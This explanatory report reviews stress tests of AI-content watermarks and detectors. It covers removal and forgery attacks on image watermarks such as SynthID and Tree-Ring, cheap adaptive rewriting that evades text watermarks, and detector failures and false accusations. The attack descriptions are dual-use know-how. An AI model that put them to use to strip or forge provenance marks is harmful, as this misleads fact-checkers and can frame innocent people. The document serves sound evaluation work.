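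Researchers disagree about how hard it is to forge a watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* describes forgery as considerably difficult for anyone without full access to the program that adds or reads the mark. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which attackers without the key partly learned the green-list rule from a large collection of marked and unmarked text. They may disagree because some watermarks are harder to forge than others. All twelve attacks in WaterPark are removal attacks, so a good score there is no evidence that a watermark resists forgery.

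### Google's threat model

Gowal and colleagues consider attempts to remove or forge the watermark, steal the watermarking model, extract its secret keys, or change the information in the mark. They don't expect to stop everyone. Because Google runs the system itself, they mainly aim to make attacks by people without inside access too expensive to carry out on a large scale. They prepare for attackers stronger than the ones they expect. When their red team finds a relevant attack, they add it to the automatic tests for later versions.

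This is a sensible way to set priorities, but outsiders can't tell from the paper how well it worked. The paper gives experimental results only for the 30 ordinary edits, and only for SynthID-O, not the version Google uses in its own products.

The paper also explains why flaws in how the system adds marks are more urgent than flaws in the detector. Google can update the detector at any time, but it can't change the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded.

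The threat model changes when more people use the system. As long as Google keeps both the embedder and the detector to itself, outsiders don't get pairs of the same picture with and without the watermark, which make attacks much easier. Companies that use the watermark as a service do get those pairs. Since the paper appeared, OpenAI has adopted SynthID for its images and opened a public checker, so tests based on the earlier arrangements may underestimate today's attackers.

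### What a break does to someone who relies on the tool

Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 pictures, and 500 of them (5%) are AI-made. Its detector has a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate, so it flags 450 of the AI-made pictures and 95 of the 9,500 others. That leaves 9,455 unflagged pictures, 50 of which (about 0.5%) are AI-made.

In general, if a share p of the items is AI-made, the share of AI-made items among the unflagged ones is

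p(1 − TPR) / [p(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)]

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

If attacks cut the true-positive rate to 30%, the detector misses 350 AI-made pictures, about 3.6% of the 9,755 it leaves unflagged. An unflagged picture is then nearly seven times as likely to be AI-made as it was before the attacks. Without a detector, that chance would be 5%, so the newsroom gains little by relying on this one.

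Flags also become less reliable, although the false-positive rate hasn't changed. Before the attacks, about 83% of the flagged pictures were AI-made. Afterwards, only 61% are, because the detector still flags 95 real pictures but now flags only 150 AI-made ones. The newsroom may not notice any of this, because the drop from 545 flags to 245 could just as well mean that people are sending in fewer AI-made pictures.

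These figures assume the 30% rate applies to all the AI-made pictures. If only one in ten of them was attacked, the overall true-positive rate is 84%, and about 0.8% of the unflagged pictures are AI-made.

### Why passing is weak evidence

Suppose a tester makes 300 random edits and the detector finds the mark every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

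But that conclusion holds only for edits chosen in the same random way. If 1% of edits work and an attacker can check each result, 100 independent tries give a 63% chance of finding one that does. An adaptive attacker can do much better by working out where the detector is weak. Some kind of edit may nearly always work but almost never appear in a random test. More random trials would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, but would barely help estimate how often this attacker would succeed.

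Passing a test against adaptive attackers is more informative, but the result is harder to express as a failure rate. Testers can report what access the attackers had, how skilled they were and how long they tried. Someone deciding whether to rely on the tool can then judge whether a real attacker is likely to have more access, skill or time.

### Who should be able to use the detector?

Anthropic's decision to limit access to its scanner is one answer to an older dilemma, that a detector becomes easier to evade as it becomes more accessible. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) describe this problem for forensic detectors in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*. They consulted ten people from the media, technology companies and civil society, and concluded that no single approach is best. They also suggest that secrecy can sometimes help, since fraud prevention often depends on keeping a method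 secret for a while.

Keeping a detector private prevents attackers from using it to check their work, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the maker's claims. *Warfare* (2023), a study of attacks on image watermarks, left SynthID out of its experiments for lack of access. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues reported that SynthID's verification service was open to "trusted testers". Anyone can repeat their measurements on the rival watermarks, whose models are public, but only Google and its partners can do so for SynthID-O.

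Keeping a detector private gives limited protection. Diaa and colleagues evaded four watermarks without using the company's detector, but an attacker working this way can't check whether each text will be caught. If 97% of rewritten texts escape detection, someone who publishes 100 of them should expect about three to be caught, without knowing which. With access to the detector, that person could find those three and rewrite them again.

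Attackers can also build a substitute detector, with mixed success. When Liang and colleagues used one trained on sample texts, detection of most watermarks fell below 10%, although the attack changed the wording heavily. For one watermark, 42% of the texts evaded the substitute but not the real detector. In *WAVES*, the same approach had almost no effect on StegaStamp or Stable Signature. Keeping a detector private can therefore help, but how much depends on the watermark.

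A company can offer partial access to its detector by limiting the number of queries, returning only a yes or no, or admitting only selected testers. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content has rules on access to detectors. When the method is public, as with SynthID's text watermark, researchers can test it with their own keys. Those tests don't show how a company has set up its own version, which was the difficulty Desyatirikov ran into with Claude.

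A company could get around this by giving testers a copy of its real system with a separate key. They could then check its claims without access to the detector everyone else relies on. Some risk would remain, because an attacker who got hold of the copy could practise on it, and the rewriting attack worked on keys that weren't used to develop it.

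## What have stress tests of watermarks found?

Outside researchers rarely get to test attacks on a company's live watermark with the company's own detector. Most attack academic watermarks whose code is public, and the few tests on commercial products use small samples. In these tests, attackers with neither the key nor the detector often removed most of the marks without obvious damage to the content. But the share of marks that survived varied greatly between watermarks, and some headline figures leave out marks that a detector would still have found.

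### An open competition

The largest group of attackers took part in "Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Its watermarks are now old, so the scores are only of historical interest, but newer attacks still use ideas from the entries.

*A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, by the organisers Ding, An and colleagues, describes a contest to remove watermarks from pictures, in which 298 teams made 2,722 submissions. It had two tracks of 300 pictures each. In the "beige-box" track, teams knew the watermarking method but not the key, and in the "black-box" track they knew neither. The detector ran at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Teams scored points for removing marks and for keeping the pictures looking good, and people checked the final rankings. In both tracks, the top five teams removed the mark from at least 89% of the pictures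 on average.

That figure describes the best few of 298 teams, so a typical attacker would do worse. Teams could also submit up to five times a day and see their scores, which gave them limited access to the detector. But once the winners have published their method, an attacker doesn't have to be as good as they were.

*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes the winning team's approach. In the black-box track, the team first grouped the pictures by the traces that the watermarks had left in them. The organisers had not said which pictures carried which watermark, but these traces partly revealed it.

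The fifth-placed entry, *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), removed the StegaStamp mark from all 150 of its test pictures by overwriting it with another mark. StegaStamp had withstood the substitute-detector attack in *WAVES*, but that didn't show it would withstand other attacks.

The competition did not target a company's product, so no company had to respond. The organisers released the pictures and scoring tools so that designers could test new watermarks against them.

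### UnMarker

In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2024) assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the watermark and can't query the detector. They presented the final version of the paper at a leading security conference in 2025.

An image watermark has to be invisible and survive changes such as cropping and resizing. Kassis and Hengartner argue that a signal can meet both demands only if it sits in the picture's spectrum, which describes how brightness varies across the picture. An attack that disturbs the spectrum should therefore disturb any watermark. They tested such an attack on seven watermarks, and the detector found only 43% of the marks from the one that survived best.

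A detector that still finds 43% of attacked marks at a 1% false-positive rate is useful. A flag remains good evidence that a picture is AI-made, although the absence of a flag tells you very little. The paper's conclusion that such watermarks are useless is therefore too strong. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says that UnMarker can remove any image watermark, but then gives a success rate of "more than 50 per cent" on systems including Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature.

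Other researchers have had less success with UnMarker. In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on 100 pictures for each of several watermarks and measured bit accuracy, the share of a hidden message's bits that the detector reads correctly. After UnMarker, average bit accuracy for Stable Signature was still 93.41%, and its detector needs only about 69% to detect the watermark. If more than half of the pictures had fallen below 69%, the average could not have exceeded about 85%. The result therefore contradicts Waterloo's figure, at least for the version of the attack that Cao and colleagues ran. They were comparing UnMarker with their own attack, so they had some interest in UnMarker doing badly.

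Cropping might explain part of the difference. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) compares UnMarker with ordinary image models on the Tree-Ring watermark. Without cropping, OpenAI's GPT-4o removed the mark more effectively than UnMarker. UnMarker did better than GPT-4o when it also cropped the pictures by 10%, an edit anyone can make on a phone. The detector then found 18% of the marks after UnMarker's attack and 56% after GPT-4o's.

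Designers have responded to UnMarker as well. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes a watermark meant to resist it.

### MarkNull

Cao and colleagues described their own attack, MarkNull, in August 2026. Watermarks such as Tree-Ring mark the noise a picture is made from, and the finished picture keeps a statistical link to that noise. MarkNull weakens the link. It also passes the picture through another image model, which tends to filter out marks added to the pixels. The attacker needs a freely available image model, but no key, detector or knowledge of the watermark.

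The researchers tested nine watermarks on 100 pictures each. For the eight that carry a message, they report that average bit accuracy fell from 99.81% to 53.14% (guessing would give 50%). The ninth, Tree-Ring, carries no message, so they measured how often the detector found it. That rate fell from 100% to 43%.

The average of 53.14% understates how much was left of the eight messages, because scores below 50% cancel out scores above it. Individual scores range from 41.55% for a watermark called Gaussian Shading to 64.93% for one called VINE. A score well below 50% is also a sign that something remains. Cao and colleagues explain that it means the attack has flipped many bits instead of erasing them, and a detector could look for that. On average, the eight scores were 7.3 percentage points away from 50%, in either direction.

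VINE's detector needs only 62% of the bits to match, so it would still detect the mark in a picture with the average score. A faster version of the attack did better on VINE, where 56% of the bits matched, but worse on Tree-Ring, where the detector still found 63% of the marks.

However, a score above 50% doesn't always mean that some of the watermark has survived. For a watermark called HiDDeN, eight of the nine removal attacks in the comparison ended with scores between 58% and 62%, but the detector may give about that score to any unmarked picture. To find out how much of a watermark has survived, testers should compare the result with results from real unmarked pictures, as Gowal and colleagues did when they counted SynthID's false alarms.

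MarkNull's larger advance may be its speed. In the researchers' tests, UnMarker took more than 700 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics processor, while the fast version of MarkNull took half a second. At those speeds, one processor could treat about five pictures an hour with UnMarker and about 7,200 with MarkNull. The difference matters mainly to someone who wants to flood a platform with fakes rather than post a single one.

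Cao and colleagues judged the damage with automatic measures, so their claim that people can't see it still needs testing on people.

### How strong is the evidence against SynthID?

In the same paper, the researchers also tested MarkNull against SynthID. They made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, attacked them with both versions of MarkNull, and asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether each one carried the mark. Gemini found no marks after either attack.

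Six older attacks, including UnMarker, also succeeded on all 20 pictures, and one simple attack failed on all 20. If these results are right, SynthID had been vulnerable to removal for some time, and MarkNull's contribution was to damage the picture less. With so few pictures, the true success rate of the attacks that worked could be as low as about 86%, which would still be a serious failure for SynthID. An attack with that rate would succeed on all 20 pictures about 5% of the time.

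The detector is the weak point of the test. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (The Intercept, January 2026) described how Google's tool gave conflicting answers about one picture the White House had posted. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) later found that Gemini seemed to repeat its answer about the first file in a chat whenever a user uploaded another. Google said on 16 July that it had resolved the issue.

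Every SynthID result in the MarkNull paper is either 0% or 100%. Perhaps each attack worked every time or not at all, but the Gemini bug would produce the same pattern if someone checked all the pictures from one attack in a single chat. The test would be easy to repeat now, because Google fully released its SynthID detector for images and videos on 7 October (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Cao and colleagues wrote that they would report their findings to Google.

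A separate claim about SynthID is still in dispute. In April 2026, a developer using the name Aloshdenny published code and said in an article that they had reverse-engineered the image watermark. Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato* reports that the developer compared 200 plain pictures made with Gemini and identified frequencies that carry the signal. The approach works only if part of the signal is the same from picture to picture.

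Aloshdenny, the developer, did not claim to have erased the watermark. At best, the tool made the detector fail to find it, which Aloshdenny took as a sign of how well Google had designed SynthID. Google spokesperson Myriam Khan told The Verge that it was incorrect to say the tool could systematically remove SynthID watermarks, and called SynthID robust and effective.

Both statements could be true. A tool that sometimes stops the detector from reading a mark with confidence doesn't "systematically remove" the mark, which may still be in the picture. But for someone passing off an AI-made picture as a photograph, making the mark unreadable works as well as removing it.

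An independent tester could settle most of this with several hundred new SynthID pictures of different sizes and from different Google models. The tester would run the developer's tool on some of them, leave the rest untouched, and add pictures that never had the mark. Someone who didn't know which was which would then run every picture through Google's detector and count the "marked", "not marked" and undecided results separately. With 300 treated pictures, the measured success rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

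Google could show how much of the signal was left by publishing its detector's raw scores for the same files. Punto Informatico points out that a complete break would also let people add the watermark to real pictures. The tester would have to try that separately, on genuine photographs.

### Covering one watermark with another

The competition entry that overwrote StegaStamp was an early example of a more general weakness. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) observe that adding a watermark and removing one are nearly the same task, because both require a change that people can't see but that alters the detector's result. They covered each of eight watermarks with six others or with a second copy of itself where possible, on two collections of pictures, for a total of 96 combinations. The attacker needs only a watermarking program that anyone can download.

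In the full attack, the attacker doesn't know which watermark a picture carries, so a classifier predicts it, and that prediction determines which mark to add on top. The table shows how much detection remained after the attack on one of the two collections, with the detector set to a 1% false-positive rate.

| Watermark | Marks still detected | Message bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3% | 51% |
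| Stable Signature | 4% | 54% |
| Video Seal | 5% | 52% |
| StegaStamp | 22% | 59% |
| Tree-Ring | 28% | no message |
| ZoDiac | 46% | no message |
| WAM | 86% | 71% |
| RoSteALS | 99% | 75% |

After the attack, the detector still found the RoSteALS watermark in nearly every picture, so the watermark could still be used to show that a picture was marked. But a quarter of the bits were wrong, too many to recover the message, so the watermark could no longer be used to trace a picture to a user or company.

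WAM's 86% doesn't make it robust either. An older attack that passes the picture through another model's encoder cut its detection rate to 1.4%. The same attack had no effect on StegaStamp. A designer who tried only one of these attacks could have reached the wrong conclusion about either watermark.

Bulychev and colleagues also warn that a watermark has a weakness in itself if others can tell which pictures carry it. Their classifier correctly identified which of the eight watermarks a picture had, or that it had none, 95.3% of the time on pictures like those in its training set and 87.8% on the other collection. It did this without a key or any of the official detectors.

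An attacker can use this information to choose an attack designed for that particular watermark, which usually works better than a general one. The attacker can also use the classifier as a free substitute for the official detector, to check whether an attempt to remove or forge the watermark has worked. That would undo some of the protection a company gets from keeping its detector private.

The classifier is not accurate enough to replace a real detector for honest users. On the unfamiliar collection, it misclassified about a third of the unmarked pictures as marked. For an attacker, such an error only means adding an unnecessary extra mark and slightly reducing the picture's quality, but it would be disastrous in a newsroom.

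It's less clear how much the warning applies to commercial watermarks. OpenAI says that pictures made with ChatGPT carry SynthID, so people who make one don't need a classifier to find out. They might still want one to check whether the mark is gone, but the researchers trained theirs on watermarks that anyone can add to a picture. Training one for SynthID would require many marked pictures, which are easy to get, but also closely matching unmarked ones, which are hard to get. The researchers offer their attack as a test that takes few resources and that designers can run before they deploy a watermark.

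### Rewriting marked text

The main recent result for text is an adaptive rewriting attack by Diaa and colleagues, which evaded four watermarks more than 96% of the time for under $10. In some tests, the model that wrote the watermarked text was 46 times larger than the model that rewrote it. According to MBZUAI, the researchers used rewriting models with as few as half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Using a larger model to write the original text offers little protection because the rewriting model only has to reword it.

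Larger general-purpose models were no better at evasion than the small models the researchers had adapted for it. GPT-4o wrote good text but got past the detectors less often than they did.

Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that confidence scores for SynthID's text watermark can drop greatly when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text, though the watermark copes with mild paraphrasing and a few changed words. Diaa and colleagues showed that a thorough rewrite can cost little.

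They tested research versions of the watermarks, so the 96% does not measure Claude's watermark or OpenAI's textGrain. Nils Lukas, one of the researchers, told MBZUAI that watermarks "aren't useless; they're just immature", and compared them to early ciphers, which people kept improving after others had cracked them.

### Forgery

In 2024, researchers showed that attackers could copy text watermarks as well as remove them. The result for those particular watermarks is now dated, but it exposed a general weakness. According to Diaa and colleagues, an attack by Jovanović and colleagues relied on collecting many texts marked with the same key.

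The green-list example, in which the watermark raised the share of green words from 50% to 65%, shows why a large collection of text reveals the secret. A word that normally appears 100 times would appear about 130 times if green and about 70 if red. Chance usually shifts such a count by only about 10, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. When the list changes with the preceding words, the attacker must count each word together with the words before it. Each of these combinations is much rarer, so the attacker needs far more text.

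MBZUAI notes that other papers at the same 2025 conference studied how to steal watermark keys and plant false marks to frame innocent people.

Bulychev and colleagues added a second watermark to images that already had one, then checked whether the new one could be read. When the first watermark was of a different kind, the detector found the new one every time and read about 99% of its message correctly. When both were of the same kind, the results were nearly as good for most methods, though bit accuracy fell to 83% for RoSteALS and 78% for WAM. Someone who adds a watermark to an already marked image can therefore claim to have made it.

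This is a limited kind of forgery, because the attackers used public programs to add their own messages. To make a photograph look like Google's work, they would need a way to add Google's mark. They might do this by having a Google tool make a trivial edit to a real photograph, since Lead Stories describes a SynthID mark as a sign that AI tools made *or edited* a file. The mark would be genuine, but anyone who took it to mean that the whole scene was invented would be wrong.

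Forgery can do more harm than removal because it makes a flag less reliable, and a flag is the more informative of the detector's two answers. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-made pictures and 0.1% of real ones, so a flag is 900 times as likely on an AI-made picture as on a real one. If removal attacks halve the detection rate to 45%, a flag is still 450 times as likely. But if forgers put the mark on just 1% of real pictures, about 1.1% of real pictures get flagged, and the ratio falls to about 82.

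Removing a watermark mainly weakens the conclusion people can draw from a missing one, which was never strong, whereas forging a watermark creates false evidence that looks strong. A politician could use a forged watermark to dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. Forgers would also pick the pictures that matter most, so the share of false marks could be much higher among disputed photographs than among pictures in general.

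A watermark that people use as evidence against somebody needs to be harder to forge than to remove, but most of the tests described here measured only removal. Forgery doesn't necessarily cause more harm in total, since removal is usually easier and a convincing fake with no mark can ruin someone's life.

### When nobody is attacking

Meta's detector failed in July 2026 without any specialist attack. In a Reuters test carried by GDN Online, it missed 22 of 40 cropped pictures (55%). With a sample that small, the true miss rate for pictures cropped in the same way is probably between about 40% and 69%.

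AI or Not, a company that sells a competing detector, ran a larger test with 205 pictures and reported that Meta's tool caught 35%. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the figure is compatible with Reuters' 45%. It also quotes Meta's launch post, which said the mark stays intact "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Meta later told Reuters that heavy cropping could remove the signal, which described the tool more accurately.

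Siwei Lyu, who studies fake media at the University at Buffalo and had not tested Meta's tool, told Reuters that watermarks can work very well until an edit weakens the signal. Lyu added that the effect of cropping depends on the watermark's design (University at Buffalo, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, 2026).

People crop pictures in ordinary use, so misses after cropping affect fact-checkers even if nobody attacks the tool. But Reuters cropped its pictures heavily. Unless people usually crop that much, Meta's tool should miss well under 55% of the Muse Image pictures in circulation.

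SynthID had a success that same summer. A fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread while he was largely out of public view after going to hospital. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark was still readable after people took screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms.

A case like this shows that the watermark can survive real use, but not how often it does. If the mark had been lost, nobody would have known it had been there, so the case would not have counted as a failure of SynthID. To estimate the survival rate, a tester would have to release pictures known to carry the mark, let people share them, and check every copy.

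### What the results have in common, and where they can't be compared

Many of the successful attacks use another model to redraw the picture or reword the text, without first locating the watermark. That model was never trained to add the watermark, so there is no reason to expect the watermark in its output. The same attack can therefore work on many different watermarks, and attackers benefit whenever image and language models improve, even without new research on watermarks. Theorists have proved a general version of this result under certain assumptions.

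The tests also consistently suggest that keeping the method secret protects a watermark less than its designers might hope. UnMarker and MarkNull are designed to work without knowledge of the method, and both the competition winners and Bulychev and colleagues worked out a good deal about it from the pictures.

The success rates are much harder to compare. The competition counted a picture's watermark as removed if the detector missed it at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while the UnMarker and re-watermarking tests used a 1% rate. A detector might still find a watermark at 1% that it misses at 0.1%.

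Bit accuracy is even harder to compare, because its meaning depends on message length. At least 60% of the bits will match by chance about one time in ten in a 48-bit message, but less than once in 100,000 tries in a 512-bit message. An attack that lowers bit accuracy to 60% for both therefore hides the 48-bit watermark but leaves the 512-bit one detectable.

The papers also measure damage to pictures differently. Cao and colleagues score each attack's picture quality relative to the best and worst attacks in their own comparison, so adding one terrible attack could improve the scores of the others. Bulychev and colleagues combine eight measures in a different way. Readers can't use these scores to tell whether an attack from one paper spoils pictures more than an attack from the other.

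The same attack on the same watermark can give different results. After the UnMarker attack, the detector found 46% of Tree-Ring marks in Cao and colleagues' test, but 18% in the test that allowed cropping. To rank watermarks, someone would have to run the same attacks on the same pictures, with the same false-positive rate, and have people judge the damage. The claim that attackers can always remove SynthID, which now marks images from both Google and OpenAI, is based on 20 pictures and a chatbot's answers.

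## What have tests of forensic detectors and signed metadata found?

Forensic detectors depend on natural differences between what AI systems and people make. In 2023, researchers argued that better language models would shrink those differences until detection became unreliable. The best text detectors have become much more accurate since then, but a new model or a deliberate rewrite can still defeat them. Image detectors have done far worse in tests. Signed metadata fails in other ways, because a misleading file can carry a valid signature.

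### A limit on every text detector

The argument rests on a theorem that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which a journal published in 2025. It connects two quantities. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks AI text above human text. It is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are statistically. It is 0 if people and the model produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. For any detector,

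AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

A simple case shows where that number comes from. Suppose a fifth of AI texts are ones no person would write, a fifth of human texts are ones the model would never write, and the rest could equally well come from either. If we pick one AI text and one human text at random, there is a 36% chance that at least one is unmistakable, in which case the detector ranks the pair correctly. In the other 64% of cases it has to guess and is right half the time, so it ranks 36% + 32% = 68% of pairs correctly overall.

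A related limit matters more to anyone who fears a false accusation. A detector's true-positive rate can't exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two sources of text, but it doesn't give the total variation distance (TV) between real ones. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that TV would fall as models improved. Their evidence came from artificial data and from GPT-2-family models, which are now very old.

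Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a checker often has more than one text. For example, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. As the number of independent samples grows, the total variation distance between collections of human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text, so halving TV requires about four times as many samples.

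Suppose the only clue is a habit that appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2 for a single text, about 0.47 for a collection of ten texts, and about 0.96 for a collection of 100. A longer text also raises TV, as long as the extra sentences contain new evidence.

The reply is convincing for social media accounts but less so for a student who hands in one essay. Sentences in an essay depend on each other, so they give less evidence than separate samples would. A person may also have written some of the essay's sentences.

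### How accurate are the newest text detectors?

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked to judge each text, both caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. On 9,687 human documents in English, Pangram raised no false alarms and Gemini raised one. One of the researchers works at Pangram's maker, but Gemini was about as accurate.

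By the same theorem, if a detector catches 97% of AI texts with almost no false alarms, TV must be at least about 0.97 for the texts in the test. Human and AI writing have therefore not converged as feared, at least when models write in their usual style. Training or prompting a model to imitate a particular writer could still lower TV.

General-purpose models have quickly become better detectors. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. Mixed authorship remains harder to judge, and when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose 81% of the time.

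This progress also helps attackers. Someone trying to evade a private detector can now rent a general-purpose model that performs about as well and use it to check each rewrite, although evading one doesn't guarantee evading the other.

Detectors are weak on text from unfamiliar models even when nobody is trying to fool them. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors using a collection of more than six million AI-written texts. The detectors were easily fooled by altered text, a change in how the model chose its words, or an unfamiliar model. Those detectors and models are now outdated, but the problem with unfamiliar models has persisted.

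Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT existed (*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*). For each company, they trained detectors on its older models and tested them on its next model. The false-positive rate was 1%.

For 18 of the 20 models with a predecessor, these detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two models' vocabulary also differed most from that of their predecessors. Detection rates can therefore stay high for several releases and then drop sharply with the next, rather than decline gradually as a detector ages.

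When Nakajima and Mizuno ran a separate detector for each of 23 models, almost no AI rewrites escaped detection, but 11.9% of the human abstracts triggered at least one detector. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false alarms at 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

They also tested Pangram 3.3.2, which wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. But the share of AI rewrites it missed depended heavily on the model used, ranging from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

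NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to reject 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of those in one of its tracks. If the false-positive rate for those papers was as low as for the abstracts, probably few or none of the rejected papers were written entirely without AI. But papers written with a model that Pangram fails to detect would have passed the check.

The 97% and the 79.8% can both be correct. Desai and colleagues measured Pangram on texts a model had written from scratch, while Nakajima and Mizuno used rewritten human work and an older version of the detector, which Pangram retired on 30 September. It isn't safe to assume that version 4.1 has solved the problem until someone repeats their test with it.

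A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which labels a school treats as evidence of AI writing. Both Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, can classify a text as "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and low-confidence results as well raised the rate about tenfold.

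### What happens when someone changes the text?

In their 2023 stress test, Sadasivan and colleagues used a small language model to paraphrase AI-written news articles, exploiting the detectors' dependence on exact wording. This attack required no access to the detector. It lowered the AUROC of DetectGPT, a well-known detector at the time, from 96.5% to 59.8%. A trained detector from OpenAI was more robust. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its true-positive rate fell from 100% to about 92%, and to 80% when the attacker could see the detector's scores and choose the best of ten paraphrases.

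Paraphrasing has since become a standard part of detector tests, and one well-known paraphrasing model has lost much of its effect. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested it against nine openly available detectors. It reduced the true-positive rate of one of them, Binoculars, only from 74% to 68%. But they cite newer work in which a model trained specifically to evade detectors cut the average true-positive rate to 0.1%.

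Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms also helped AI-generated text evade detection, while preserving most of its meaning. Binoculars' true-positive rate fell to 30%, because it relies on language models' tendency to produce highly predictable words, and less likely synonyms weaken that evidence. Two trained classifiers' detection rates fell much less, but they had caught fewer than a quarter of the texts before the substitution.

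Most stress tests alter only the AI-written text. Shill and Nandi also altered the human text, because people run their writing through grammar checkers and formatting software too. They set each detector to flag 1% of unaltered human documents, then added invisible characters to the texts. In one collection, two of the nine detectors flagged every altered human document. The detector Binoculars flagged 62% of the altered human documents in one collection and 31% in the other.

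Anyone who can edit a person's file could also use these invisible changes to make honest work look AI-written. A simple remedy is to clean the text before checking it, which lowered the false-positive rate of one of the worst-affected detectors from 98.5% to 1.0% in the researchers' test. Cleaning can't undo synonym substitutions, because the detector has no record of the original words.

Some detectors appeared to improve when the researchers altered only the AI text, because the alteration raised its scores. The improvement disappeared when they altered the human text in the same way, so a test on AI text alone could have missed the problem.

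### What has premature reliance cost?

OpenAI released a text classifier in January 2023. By the company's figures, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, in a class where one essay in ten was AI-written, about three-quarters of the flagged essays would have been written by humans. OpenAI warned people not to base decisions mainly on the classifier, and withdrew it that July because of low accuracy.

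Some teachers used tools that nobody had validated for detecting AI writing. In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written the class's essays and threatened to fail students based on its answers. The university later said that it had cleared several of them and that nobody had failed the course over this. Chatbots at the time could not reliably identify their own writing, though their answers sounded confident.

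A detector can have a low false-positive rate on average but a high one for a small group of writers. Shill and Nandi cite a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The best current detectors make far fewer false accusations overall, but a school with many non-native speakers should still ask for the false-positive rate on their writing.

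In May 2026, critics also accused a professional writer, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, was ridiculed for investigating by asking Claude. The author was cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months early, because newer models detect AI writing well. That is a reasonable defence of the method today, but Granta had no such evidence when it relied on Claude's answer.

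Advertising has made people more likely to rely on detectors prematurely. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which is close to random guessing if half the texts are AI-written. The commission alleged that the underlying model was effective only on academic writing. Its final order forbids Workado from making claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence.

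Companies still advertise very high accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) records claims of 99.98% for Pangram 3.0 and 99.76% for GPTZero. These figures may be correct for the texts in the companies' tests, but Nakajima and Mizuno's result for Muse-Glimmer shows that they may be a poor guide to accuracy on the next model or on text that a person and a model wrote together.

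### Tracing an image to its generator

Image generators leave faint traces, called fingerprints, in their pictures. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) attacked 14 methods that use these traces to identify which of 12 generators made a picture of a face. They considered removal attacks, which hide the true generator, and forgery attacks, which make the picture appear to come from a different generator. The changes had to be too small to notice, as judged by automatic measures of picture quality.

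The strongest attacker had full access to the fingerprinting system and could calculate which pixel changes would make it fail. This attacker removed fingerprints more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods. A weaker attacker knew only which generators were under consideration and trained a substitute system on their pictures. This attacker succeeded more than half the time against nine methods.

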